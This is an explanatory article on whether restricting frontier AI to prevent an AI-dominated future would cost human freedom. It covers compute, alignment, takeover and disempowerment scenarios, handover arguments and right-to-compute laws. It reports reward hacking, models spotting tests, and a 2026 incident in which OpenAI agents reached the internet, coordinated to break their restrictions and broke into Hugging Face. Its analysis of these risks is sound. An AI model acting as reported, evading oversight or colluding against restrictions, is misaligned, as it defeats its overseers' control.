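# Human freedom and restrictions on AI development: the trade-off in preventing an AI-dominated future

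## How advanced AI is built and how the dispute arose

Some researchers fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will become capable enough to escape human control and determine humanity's future. They want governments to limit or prohibit the most advanced systems before that happens, and a growing number of politicians agree. Opponents argue that such limits would take away important freedoms, and that enforcing limits strict enough to work would require an authoritarian state. People could therefore lose their freedom either to AI or to government measures against it.

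The dispute is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the work of building them. Many AI companies say they aim to build superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, but nobody has done so yet.

As of December 2026, AI agents (systems that pursue a goal on a computer with little supervision) often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI also writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. It could later take over AI research. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues call on governments to halt development before that happens, because automated researchers might produce far more capable successors within months or a few years. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research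 Institute, a Berkeley organisation that argues for a worldwide halt.

### Training a model and running it

A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, and programmers don't choose their values.

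Training sets the network's weights. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the network an enormous quantity of text, images or audio. A language model predicts the next piece of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the next stage, post-training, developers show the model examples of good work. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a person or a program scores the model's outputs and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

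Engineers usually measure a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Nvidia's H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so a single H100 running at full speed would need about 127 years. Ten thousand of them could finish in under five days at that speed, but a couple of weeks is more realistic because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data.

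Inference, the running of a finished model, takes much less computing power than training. A user types a question and the model's weights, now fixed, turn it into an answer. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a cluster of only a few. Serving millions of customers at once still takes a great many chips. Newer "reasoning" models narrow the gap between training and inference slightly, because they become more capable by computing for longer before they answer.

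The weights are data, and those of the best open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett, another of Scher's co-authors, concludes from this that governments would find it far easier to prevent the training of a dangerous model than to contain it afterwards. Even a government that deleted such a model might be unable to prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy.

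### The chips, and what weakens control over them

An H100 chip cost about $34,000 on its release in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress. The group finds that chips and computing time make up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading companies for which it has a breakdown. Anthropic, one of those companies, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

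Few firms can make these chips. Nvidia's designs supplied over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Google, Amazon and AMD design their own, but TSMC manufactures nearly all of the world's supply, mostly in Taiwan. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the fast memory in each chip. TSMC and the memory makers depend on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build.

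Plans to restrict AI lean heavily on this bottleneck. Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, compares large amounts of computation to enriched uranium, which is scarce, expensive and hard to produce, whereas software crosses borders trivially and costs almost nothing to copy. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at human level across all cognitive work.)

Restrictions on the supply of AI chips are only partly effective. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules several times. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers nevertheless brought chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. Huawei also makes AI chips through its own manufacturing chain, and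 these made up about 6% of the world's total in 2025.

Algorithmic progress is harder to stop than smuggling. It includes improvements in method, such as better training data, that let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, but calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

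The timeline varies widely across that range. If a capability needs 10,000 chips today, a single chip would be enough in a little over thirteen years at 2-fold a year, four years at 10-fold, and less than two and a half years at 50-fold. This calculation is crude and may well exaggerate how fast the ability to train dangerous models would spread to small machines, because some of the largest improvements seem to help mainly in large training runs. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Other savings come from distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one that someone has to build first. Barnett still expects that limits on compute would eventually fail if progress continued unabated, for example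 once a single consumer graphics card was enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Nobody knows what would happen to the rate of progress if AI did the research. That depends on what economists of AI call the returns to software research, which measures how well extra research effort turns into extra progress. In the standard model, progress accelerates if the value is above 1, because each improvement speeds up the next, and gradually slows if it is below 1. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. They also leave out the possibility that the best new methods need ever larger training runs, in which case a shortage of chips would slow progress.

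Some developers keep a finished model's weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Researchers and small firms benefit considerably from these. But a developer can't recall an open-weight model after release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on a general index of capability. Its *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. If these lags persist, anyone with a modest computing cluster will be able to do by next summer what the leading companies can do this winter.

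### Why alignment is unsolved

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers have no method that guarantees this, partly because they cannot write a goal directly into a model's weights. Instead, they score the model's behavior during training, and the algorithm strengthens whatever produced the high scores. That might be the intended goal or some other tendency that earned the same scores in the situations that came up during training.

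Researchers can't tell which it is by reading the weights. They can identify some features inside a network and connect them to particular inputs or outputs, but Scher and colleagues stress that no one can say with any certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training.

AI models fail in several known ways. They sometimes "reward hack", finding a trick that earns the score without doing the task. Users can still get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, so good test results are less reassuring than they look. The most striking reported case became public in July 2026. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had found their own way onto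 the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, coordinating to break the restrictions on them, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. That account comes from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, which is hardly a neutral source.

In 2023 Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, offered a more hopeful reading of the record. She argued that developers' success at getting language models to behave, for instance to refuse requests for racist text, suggested that alignment was going fairly well. Critics replied that this kind of training could produce a model that says agreeable things to the people with power over it while pursuing different goals. *Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's account of the debate, records no resolution. Incidents like the one at OpenAI make Belrose's optimism harder to share, but they don't confirm the critics' worst fear either, since misbehaviour that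 people eventually caught is poor evidence that models can hide their goals permanently.

### From the first proposals to the bills of 2026

Proposals to hold back dangerous technology are older than today's AI. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy urged humanity to stop pursuing certain technologies, including robotics, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued against giving up technologies so broadly.

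The present dispute took shape in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter, which had thousands of signatories, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Later that year, people who already agreed that AI might be catastrophic debated pausing it. According to Astral Codex Ten, the organisers could not find a participant to defend a six-month pause.

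Calls for outright prohibition came in 2025. Aguirre's essay appeared in the spring, followed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Late in the year, tens of thousands of people signed a public statement against superintelligence.

By September 2026, proposals to ban superintelligence had reached two legislatures. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) attributes this to growing fears of AI systems escaping human control. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September to prohibit superintelligence, which the government opposes (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled an American bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until federal safety rules exist. Fortune's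 *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass Congress.

### Two questions that often run together

People who argue about AI policy often conflate two questions. One is whether any restriction on frontier AI would be right, given its drawbacks and what it might prevent. The other is whether a restriction could work without authoritarian rule. Answering one doesn't answer the other. Someone who believes that superintelligence would probably end human self-government, and that only a police state could stop it, faces a real dilemma. But a person who thinks the danger is small can oppose a ban without holding any view about police states.

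The 2023 debate concerned both whether a pause was necessary and whether it would lead to tyranny. Belrose thought that alignment was going well, which would make a pause unnecessary. She also thought that a successful treaty would require some level of global tyranny, a reason to reject a pause even if it were necessary. David Manheim, who defended a pause, replied that no such treaty had led to global tyranny so far. If Manheim is right, his reply weakens the tyranny objection but does not address the dispute over alignment. Scher and colleagues separate the two questions more clearly than most. They argue for a halt because of the danger of extinction, and separately admit that their proposed agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", which they judge to be smaller than the authoritarian risk on the current course.

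Manheim concluded from the debate that the two camps differed mainly in their predictions and much less in their values. Optimists about alignment opposed a pause, while most pessimists were willing to accept evidence that a specific system was safe. The question of authoritarian rule depends just as much on predictions, but about hardware. A cluster of 100,000 chips, at around 1,000 watts each, draws about 100 megawatts. As long as training a dangerous model takes a facility like that, inspectors could do most of their work at data centres and chip factories. If a desktop computer were enough, the same prohibition would have to extend to computers in people's homes. Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress implies that desktop computers could become sufficient in a few years or in well over a decade.

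## What an AI-dominated future means

In an AI-dominated future, AI systems, not humans, determine what happens to humanity. Humans might die out, or they might live long and comfortable lives. Some versions of this future have serious defenders.

AI systems could seize power, or they could gain it gradually as they replace humans in the jobs and offices that give people influence. Humans could also hand power to them deliberately. People often discuss a fourth possibility, in which a few humans use AI to rule everyone else. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores how human-level AI might concentrate the global economy and break democratic institutions. Rule by a few is human domination unless the rulers can no longer overrule their AI systems, in which case AI is in charge.

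### Sudden takeover

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, defined an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now (Toronto lectures, November 2026, quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). Anyone who tried to stop the AI systems would be as ineffective as a lone citizen trying to stop the US military. The definition doesn't require anyone to die, but Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would, either during the takeover or soon afterwards if humans could not keep the environment habitable.

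The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects worse. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, argue that building superintelligence with anything like today's methods would probably end in human extinction. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI progress will not stop at the human level.
2. Superintelligent AI will very likely act in pursuit of goals.
3. Those goals will very likely be the wrong ones.
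4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.

They support the first step with the example of the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. This example favours their argument, because Go has fixed rules and a program can practise it millions of times. The third step depends on the alignment problem, which is unsolved.

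Small doubts about each step add up. Someone who gives each of the four steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument only about a 41% chance. That is far from certain, but it is still an enormous risk of extinction.

### Gradual disempowerment

Humans could also lose control without any AI rebelling. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well. It attributes this partly to people steering them on purpose, for example by voting or boycotting a company, but more to the fact that these systems have always depended on people.

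Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and payment for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. Businesses make what ordinary people want because ordinary people have money, and most of them earn it by working. If AI did the same work better and more cheaply, most of that money would go elsewhere, and businesses would have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

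Governments need people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police officers who are willing to follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live off income such as oil revenue. Their citizens engage less in politics because they pay little tax, and their rulers can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. A government that lived off taxes on AI profits would be in a similar position. Automated police and surveillance might also let it break up a protest movement before the movement put pressure on anyone.

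The paper makes a parallel argument about culture. An ideology that badly harms its followers has tended to disappear along with them, but if AI systems produced and spread most ideas, a harmful ideology could outlast the people it harmed.

Competition makes all this hard to stop. A company that keeps humans in charge of every decision may lose to one that doesn't, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals. Some remedies also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs, those people can still buy things, but they now rely on a government that no longer needs them.

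The outcome could be mild or severe. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder version relative disempowerment, in which humans may be richer than today but their share of influence keeps shrinking. They compare it to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but marginal within modern states. In the severe version, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Neither version requires a misaligned AI in the usual sense, since every system could be doing exactly what its user asked.

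The comparison with oil states is suggestive but not decisive. Norway grew rich on oil and stayed democratic, probably in part because it was a democracy before it found oil. Today's democracies would also enter the AI transition with working institutions. But Norway still needs its citizens to staff its ministries and army, and the worry is that a government with advanced AI might not need people for that work.

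### Voluntary handover

In the third route, people hand over control deliberately. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo describes a conversation with an employee of a large AI laboratory who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. The employee didn't prefer this outcome, but saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and feared extinction more. Teslo found such thinking common in San Francisco, where people call the idea "handover". Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction, provided people had first satisfied themselves it was fully aligned.

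It is unclear how common the view is. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) reports an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, though this is a personal impression rather than a poll result. Williams adds that the idea is extremely unpopular with the general public.

Leading AI executives publicly reject an AI-dominated future. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants humans to surrender their free will to AI, and said that legitimate democratic processes should govern the technology. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) quotes this denial and argues that his company is nevertheless racing to build machines that replace people, though nobody voted for this. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, has also warned against handing control to AI, according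 to *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* (Kanchwala, 2026).

In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) knows of only one alternative to handing control to AI that isn't at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligent AI. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has instead proposed using AI to monitor AI and keeping aligned systems far enough ahead of misaligned ones to contain them. But Mowshowitz notes that Barak expects this to fail on the current path, and that it would require a cap on the rate of progress that Barak doesn't know how to set. If they are right, no one yet has a plan for getting both superintelligence and lasting human control.

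### A benevolent custodian

Suppose an AI runs the world and keeps everyone safe and rich. It cures diseases, prevents wars and lets people live much as they like, but no vote or protest can change what it does. Is this an AI-dominated future?

By the definition above it clearly is, because the AI settles what happens to humanity. Whether humans have lost their freedom is harder to say, and the answer depends on the kind of freedom:

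- **Negative liberty** is freedom from interference by others in what one chooses to do. The custodian might well provide more of it than today's governments do, since a rich world with hardly any crime needs fewer taxes and police. A person who cares only about this kind of freedom has little to complain about while the kindness lasts.
- **Non-domination** is freedom from anyone's unaccountable power to interfere, even when that power is not used. The custodian takes it away completely. The traditional comparison is with a slave whose master happens to be kind.
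- **Collective self-determination** is a people's ability to decide its own future together. This disappears too. People could still choose their careers and friends, but they couldn't decide together to bring back human judges or to limit the number of AIs.

Teslo similarly argues that a handover would make people the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer direct, and that it is hard to see what democracy would mean there or when most of humanity would have consented. EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026) summarises two further points she makes, that a permanent transfer would bind later generations who had no part in it and that people who had given up oversight could not know whether the AI would stay benevolent. The second point should worry even someone who values only negative liberty,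 because people would have no remedy if the AI stopped being benevolent.

If humans could really take control back from the custodian, it would be a very powerful civil servant rather than a ruler. Governments already delegate decisions to central banks and courts without being dominated by them, because legislatures can rewrite the rules. But in practice, humans would have to retake control from a system that ran the economy and the security forces, at a time when few people still knew how to run either.

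### The case for letting AI decide

Some thinkers deny that human control should be preserved whatever it takes. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), the economist Robin Hanson argues that future AIs will be "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" to mean whatever shapes the behaviour of one's descendants, and says that most human genes of this kind have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. Developers are building AIs that express human tendencies such as love, law and liberty, and he expects those AIs to pass them on to their successors. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to fear AIs as alien rivals, and compares this to forbidding anyone to leave Earth in case people living in space one day outnumber those at home. On this view, demanding that AI stay aligned permanently amounts to keeping our descendants enslaved.

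Hanson's appeal to what natural selection favours is weak, because people who use contraception act against natural selection and do nothing wrong. The argument also assumes that AIs will inherit human values, but alignment researchers dispute whether current training achieves that. Hanson's comparison of AIs to children is harder to dismiss. Few people think that parents may control their grown children forever, so anyone who wants humans to rule all later minds needs to explain why. One possible reason is that children normally gain power slowly, within institutions they share with their parents, whereas a transfer to AI within a few years would take power from living people without asking them.

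Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, defends handover more directly in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026). He argues that AIs could be wiser, more virtuous and much faster than human decision-makers. He points out that almost every past society committed terrible moral errors, and thinks ours is probably committing some now. The worst future errors might concern digital minds (conscious AIs), which could eventually vastly outnumber humans. He argues that if humans ignored their interests, the harm would far exceed that of humans losing political power. He adds that societies already stop children from voting and let elected representatives make most decisions.

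The comparison with representatives fails in one important way because voters can remove representatives. Bentham's Bulldog offers a better answer, a compromise in which humans would keep full control of the solar system and AIs would decide what to do with the rest of the universe. Most people care little about distant galaxies, so they would lose little that they value. But humans would keep the solar system only as long as far more powerful AIs chose to honour the deal.

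The deepest disagreement is over whether taking part in collective decisions matters in itself. Bentham's Bulldog finds it plausible that participation matters only because it leads to good decisions. If so, a custodian that decides better is an improvement. If self-government has value of its own, the custodian's good results have to outweigh the loss of it. The argument that they would relies mostly on the number of digital minds, and nobody knows whether such minds can be conscious.

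Bentham's Bulldog also sets demanding conditions for a handover. For instance, there must be strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, and they must first prove themselves on lower-stakes work such as running a company. No current system meets these conditions. Bentham's Bulldog is therefore not arguing for a handover now, but is wary of measures that might permanently prevent one.

### How likely is it?

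Christiano opened the Toronto lectures by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer after whom the lectures are named, gave a similarly bleak message, as Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*. Christiano put the risk for the next year at about 10% and said that AI laboratories should stop their work on algorithms "right now", according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he put the three-year risk near 50% if the laboratories fail to take proactive steps.

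Together, these numbers imply that the danger grows quickly. A steady 10% a year would add up to only 27% over three years. To reach 50%, the risk in each of the second and third years would have to be about 25%.

Other estimates measure different things. Hinton has said that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years would be a reasonable figure to give governments, but in April 2024 he put the existential threat at more than 50%. Bensinger and colleagues quote both. A fivefold difference between one expert's figures is a reason not to rely on the exact numbers. All of these estimates are personal judgements about an unprecedented event, and people who study AI risk professionally are probably more worried than average. The estimates also cover only takeover or extinction, so an estimate for every kind of AI-dominated future would have to add gradual disempowerment and voluntary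 handover.

There is some direct evidence that AI systems can act together against human restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But breaking into one company is far from ruling the world, and humans could still investigate afterwards.

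Sceptics remain, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has argued for some time that AI might not be so dangerous. Pinker (2026) distinguishes AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. Alexander (2026) attacks his record of arguing this as "dishonorable" in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, and the exchange has been bad-tempered.

Hanson's Quillette essay gives more specific reasons for doubt. Innovation mostly consists of many small gains, so a huge, sudden leap by one system is unlikely. Developers monitor and test their AIs closely, so an AI would have to turn murderous abruptly. And a rogue AI would have to overpower all the other AIs as well as humanity.

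Some of these arguments look weaker than they did in 2023. Hanson thought AIs were at least decades away from replacing humans in most job tasks, which already looks too slow for software. The Hugging Face incident also weakens the assumptions that monitoring works well and that AIs would hold each other in check, although it involved agents from a single company and so is little guide to how rival systems would behave. Hanson's point about small gains has held up better, but it only counts against a sudden takeover, whereas steady progress would be enough for gradual disempowerment.

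*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies an assumption shared by the gradual scenarios, that AI progress continues uninterrupted while humans lose influence. This is questionable, because mass unemployment could turn voters against AI while their votes still counted, or cause enough disorder to slow investment. Whether people would react in time depends largely on how visible their loss of influence is. In the relative version, where most people keep getting richer, it might not be visible at all.

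## Which freedoms restrictions would limit

Under a benevolent AI custodian, people might keep their negative liberty (freedom from interference) but lose any say over their future. Restrictions on AI also limit some kinds of freedom and not others, so two people can disagree about whether a rule makes anyone less free because they have different freedoms or different people in mind. A ban on huge training runs, for example, would seriously restrict a company that planned one but hardly affect someone with a gaming PC.

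### Three accounts of freedom

Berlin (1958), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, distinguished negative from positive liberty, and most later writers start from this distinction. Negative liberty depends on how many options other people leave open to a person, whether or not the person takes them. Positive liberty means being one's own master, and a person can lack it even when every option is open, as an addict does.

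A law against companion chatbots that keep lonely users talking for hours would reduce negative liberty, because the company could no longer sell the product and customers could no longer buy it. A defender of positive liberty might still welcome the law for the sake of users who resolve every evening to stop and never manage it. Berlin distrusted this reasoning because rulers had used the idea of positive liberty to repress people, claiming to know what their subjects' true selves wanted. Campaigners who want to restrict AI for the sake of human autonomy could make the same claim. But Berlin didn't dismiss self-government. Wikipedia's *Two Concepts of Liberty* quotes a later remark in which he called it "a fundamental human need, something valuable in itself".

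The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that Berlin's two concepts leave out a third, non-domination. In his definition, one person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices without having to take account of the other's interests and opinions. A law that citizens control and can contest does not dominate them, even though it interferes with what they do.

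Suppose a minister may refuse permission for any large training run, for any reason, but has never refused one. Suppose instead that a statute bans every run above a published size and lets companies challenge its application in court. The minister has not yet reduced anyone's negative liberty, while the statute stops projects. Pettit would nevertheless worry more about the minister. Developers would need to keep the minister's goodwill, so they might hesitate to criticise the government.

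Collective self-determination belongs to a people, not to an individual. Article 1 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) gives all peoples the right to "freely determine their political status". A country's voters would be deciding their own future if they banned superintelligence in a referendum, but foreigners would be deciding it if the countries that make the chips imposed the same ban against the voters' wishes. A local engineer would lose the same negative liberty in both cases. Self-determination does not protect the engineer from the majority, which is one reason constitutions put some individual rights beyond an ordinary vote.

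### The freedoms at stake

In practice, people argue about more specific freedoms than these. The table roughly ranks the specific freedoms by how much weight courts and the public in liberal democracies usually give them.

| Freedom | Who holds it | Usual weight |
|---|---|---|
| To build and sell AI | Companies, their staff and investors | Fairly light: governments already license medicines, aircraft and reactors |
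| To own and use computers | Nearly everyone | Moderate: stronger for a laptop at home than for a data centre |
| To research and publish | Scientists and engineers, and the people who read their work | Heavy, especially in universities |
| To use AI tools | Anyone with a phone or computer | Depends on the use: heavier for a blind person who relies on AI to read than for someone making pictures |
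| To keep work and data private | Everyone, including companies | Heavy for homes and messages, lighter for business premises that inspectors already visit |

Libertarians would rank commercial freedom much higher, because people's livelihoods depend on it. American constitutional law is closer to the table's ranking. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how US courts would treat two policies: a licence for developing and releasing frontier models, and government secrecy for dangerous AI research. They expect the licence to survive most constitutional challenges and call the due process concerns "negligible". They are much less confident about secrecy, because a long line of cases protects academic freedom. Scher works for an institute that wants a worldwide halt, so a reader might discount the optimism about licensing. The doubts about secrecy are more persuasive, because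 the institute would prefer the opposite conclusion.

A cap on giant training runs mainly limits one of the less important freedoms. A government would limit more important ones if it also tried to stop ideas from spreading or monitored what people do on their computers.

### Five people under one rule

Suppose a government bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 took. Owners must register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Anyone who wants to publish a method that makes training much cheaper needs official approval. Existing models stay legal.

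**The hobbyist** owns one good graphics card, which runs at perhaps a fifth of the speed of an H100. It would take about 160 years of continuous use to reach the cap, so the cap wouldn't affect the hobbyist at first. But if the compute needed for a given capability fell 10-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, regulators would have to lower the cap to 10²¹ FLOP after three years to keep that capability out of reach. The same card could reach that in about two months. The government would then have to monitor computers in people's homes or accept that the cap no longer worked.

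**The academic** has found a new training method and tested it on a few chips. The experiment is legal, but the academic may not tell anyone about it. That takes away one of the weightiest freedoms in the table, and it means colleagues can't read the work and find its mistakes. How bad this is depends partly on the approval office. The academic is much better off if officials have to decide within a month, give reasons and defend them before a judge than if a committee can delay indefinitely and never explain itself.

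**The company** must cancel a planned training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the cap, and may lose billions of dollars. But the loss is mostly commercial, and the company can still sell its existing models and run them on its chips. A cap that also binds its rivals harms it less than stopping alone would, because no competitor can use the delay to overtake it.

**Chatbot users** would notice nothing at first, because today's models would stay online. They would miss out on next year's better models, but few people think anyone has a right to a product that doesn't exist yet. Privacy is a more immediate concern. Users' conversations pass through registered clusters, and if inspectors monitor what those clusters compute, some inspection methods could expose what users typed.

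**The patient** is waiting for a drug that AI might discover, but nobody has forbidden the patient to do anything. Berlin held that being unable to get something is not in itself a lack of political liberty, though it can be if other people's arrangements cause it, as the government's restriction might here. The effect on the patient depends largely on how the rule treats specialised models. The biotechnology company EvolutionaryScale used slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train ESM3, a model that designs proteins, so a 10²⁴ FLOP cap on all models would have blocked it. An exemption for biology would help if regulators could stop companies from labelling general-purpose models as biology. The drug would probably be delayed less than AI would, because clinical trials take years regardless. A patient who dies waiting still loses more than the academic does, although the academic has a much clearer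 complaint about liberty.

### Right to compute laws

Some American legislators want to protect computing before such rules arrive. Montana was the first jurisdiction in the world to enact a "right to compute", according to the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires any state or local restriction on people's ability to privately own computational resources, or to use them for lawful purposes, to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

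This resembles strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that American courts apply to laws. The government must show that its aim is of the highest importance, that the restriction is needed to achieve it, and that no gentler measure would do. The Act defines computational resources broadly enough to cover algorithms, sensors and cryptography as well as hardware, and it does not distinguish between a laptop and a data centre.

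The Act names four interests that count as compelling:

- making sure that critical infrastructure under AI control has a risk management policy
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
- preventing nuisances from data centres

The list is open-ended, so a court could add the prevention of an AI catastrophe. Few judges would deny that human survival is important enough. Montana would have more trouble showing that a cap on training was necessary and narrow. A cap would stop harmless training runs along with dangerous ones, and it would prevent little if the developer could move to Wyoming.

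The Act also puts one duty on people who let an AI system make consequential decisions in running critical infrastructure. They must write a risk management policy that takes account of recognised standards. An earlier version of the bill would have required a way to shut such systems down, but legislators replaced that requirement with the policy.

The Act protects less than its name suggests. It does not override federal law, so Congress could still ban superintelligence in Montana. A future Montana legislature could also repeal the Act by an ordinary vote. Legislators tied the right to the property and free-expression clauses of the state constitution, but the courts would have to decide whether those clauses protect computing without the Act.

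Montana still appears to be the only state with a right-to-compute law. In New Hampshire, the House passed a similar bill in March 2026, but it went to interim study after reaching the Senate and, as Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) records, did not become law. The House had already killed a proposal to put the right in the state constitution. An Ohio committee approved an amended bill in June 2026, but the full House had not passed it by August. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would bind state agencies and local governments but not the legislature, which could still pass a statewide ban. South Carolina's bill was in committee in March, and Idaho's never left committee.

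The bills share a source. Montana's text is nearly identical to model legislation from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for states to copy, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*. Critics quoted in the article expect large companies to benefit most, because the laws would make it harder for towns and states to regulate the companies' AI projects.

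In *Right to Compute Explained*, Barkley and Chinault focus on ordinary people. They imagine officials telling a family that its home server is too powerful to run without special approval. They cite SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers above a certain scale, as one example of a step in this direction. They concede that the bill's thresholds were meant to cover only the largest developers, but fear that later rules would cover smaller ones. That fear has some basis, because regulators would have a reason to keep lowering any threshold as the compute needed for a given AI capability falls.

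### Code, weights and outputs as speech

A federal ban would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which forbids Congress from abridging the freedom of speech. How much the amendment would constrain a ban depends on which part of an AI system a court is considering.

Since the cryptography litigation of the 1990s, American courts have treated some source code as speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. The latest major ruling came in February 2026, when a federal appeals court rejected Defense Distributed's challenge to New Jersey's restrictions on the computer files it publishes for 3D-printing firearms. Judge Krause (2026) wrote in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that the case broke "fresh ground". According to Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*, the court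 held that whoever claims protection must show that the particular use of the code communicates something and isn't merely functional.

Everytown, a gun-control group, was celebrating a win. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) described the same decision as somewhat reassuring for technology companies, since the judges accepted that code can be protected and faulted Defense Distributed for not presenting enough facts. The court refused a rehearing in April. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more", arguing that the appeals courts now disagree.

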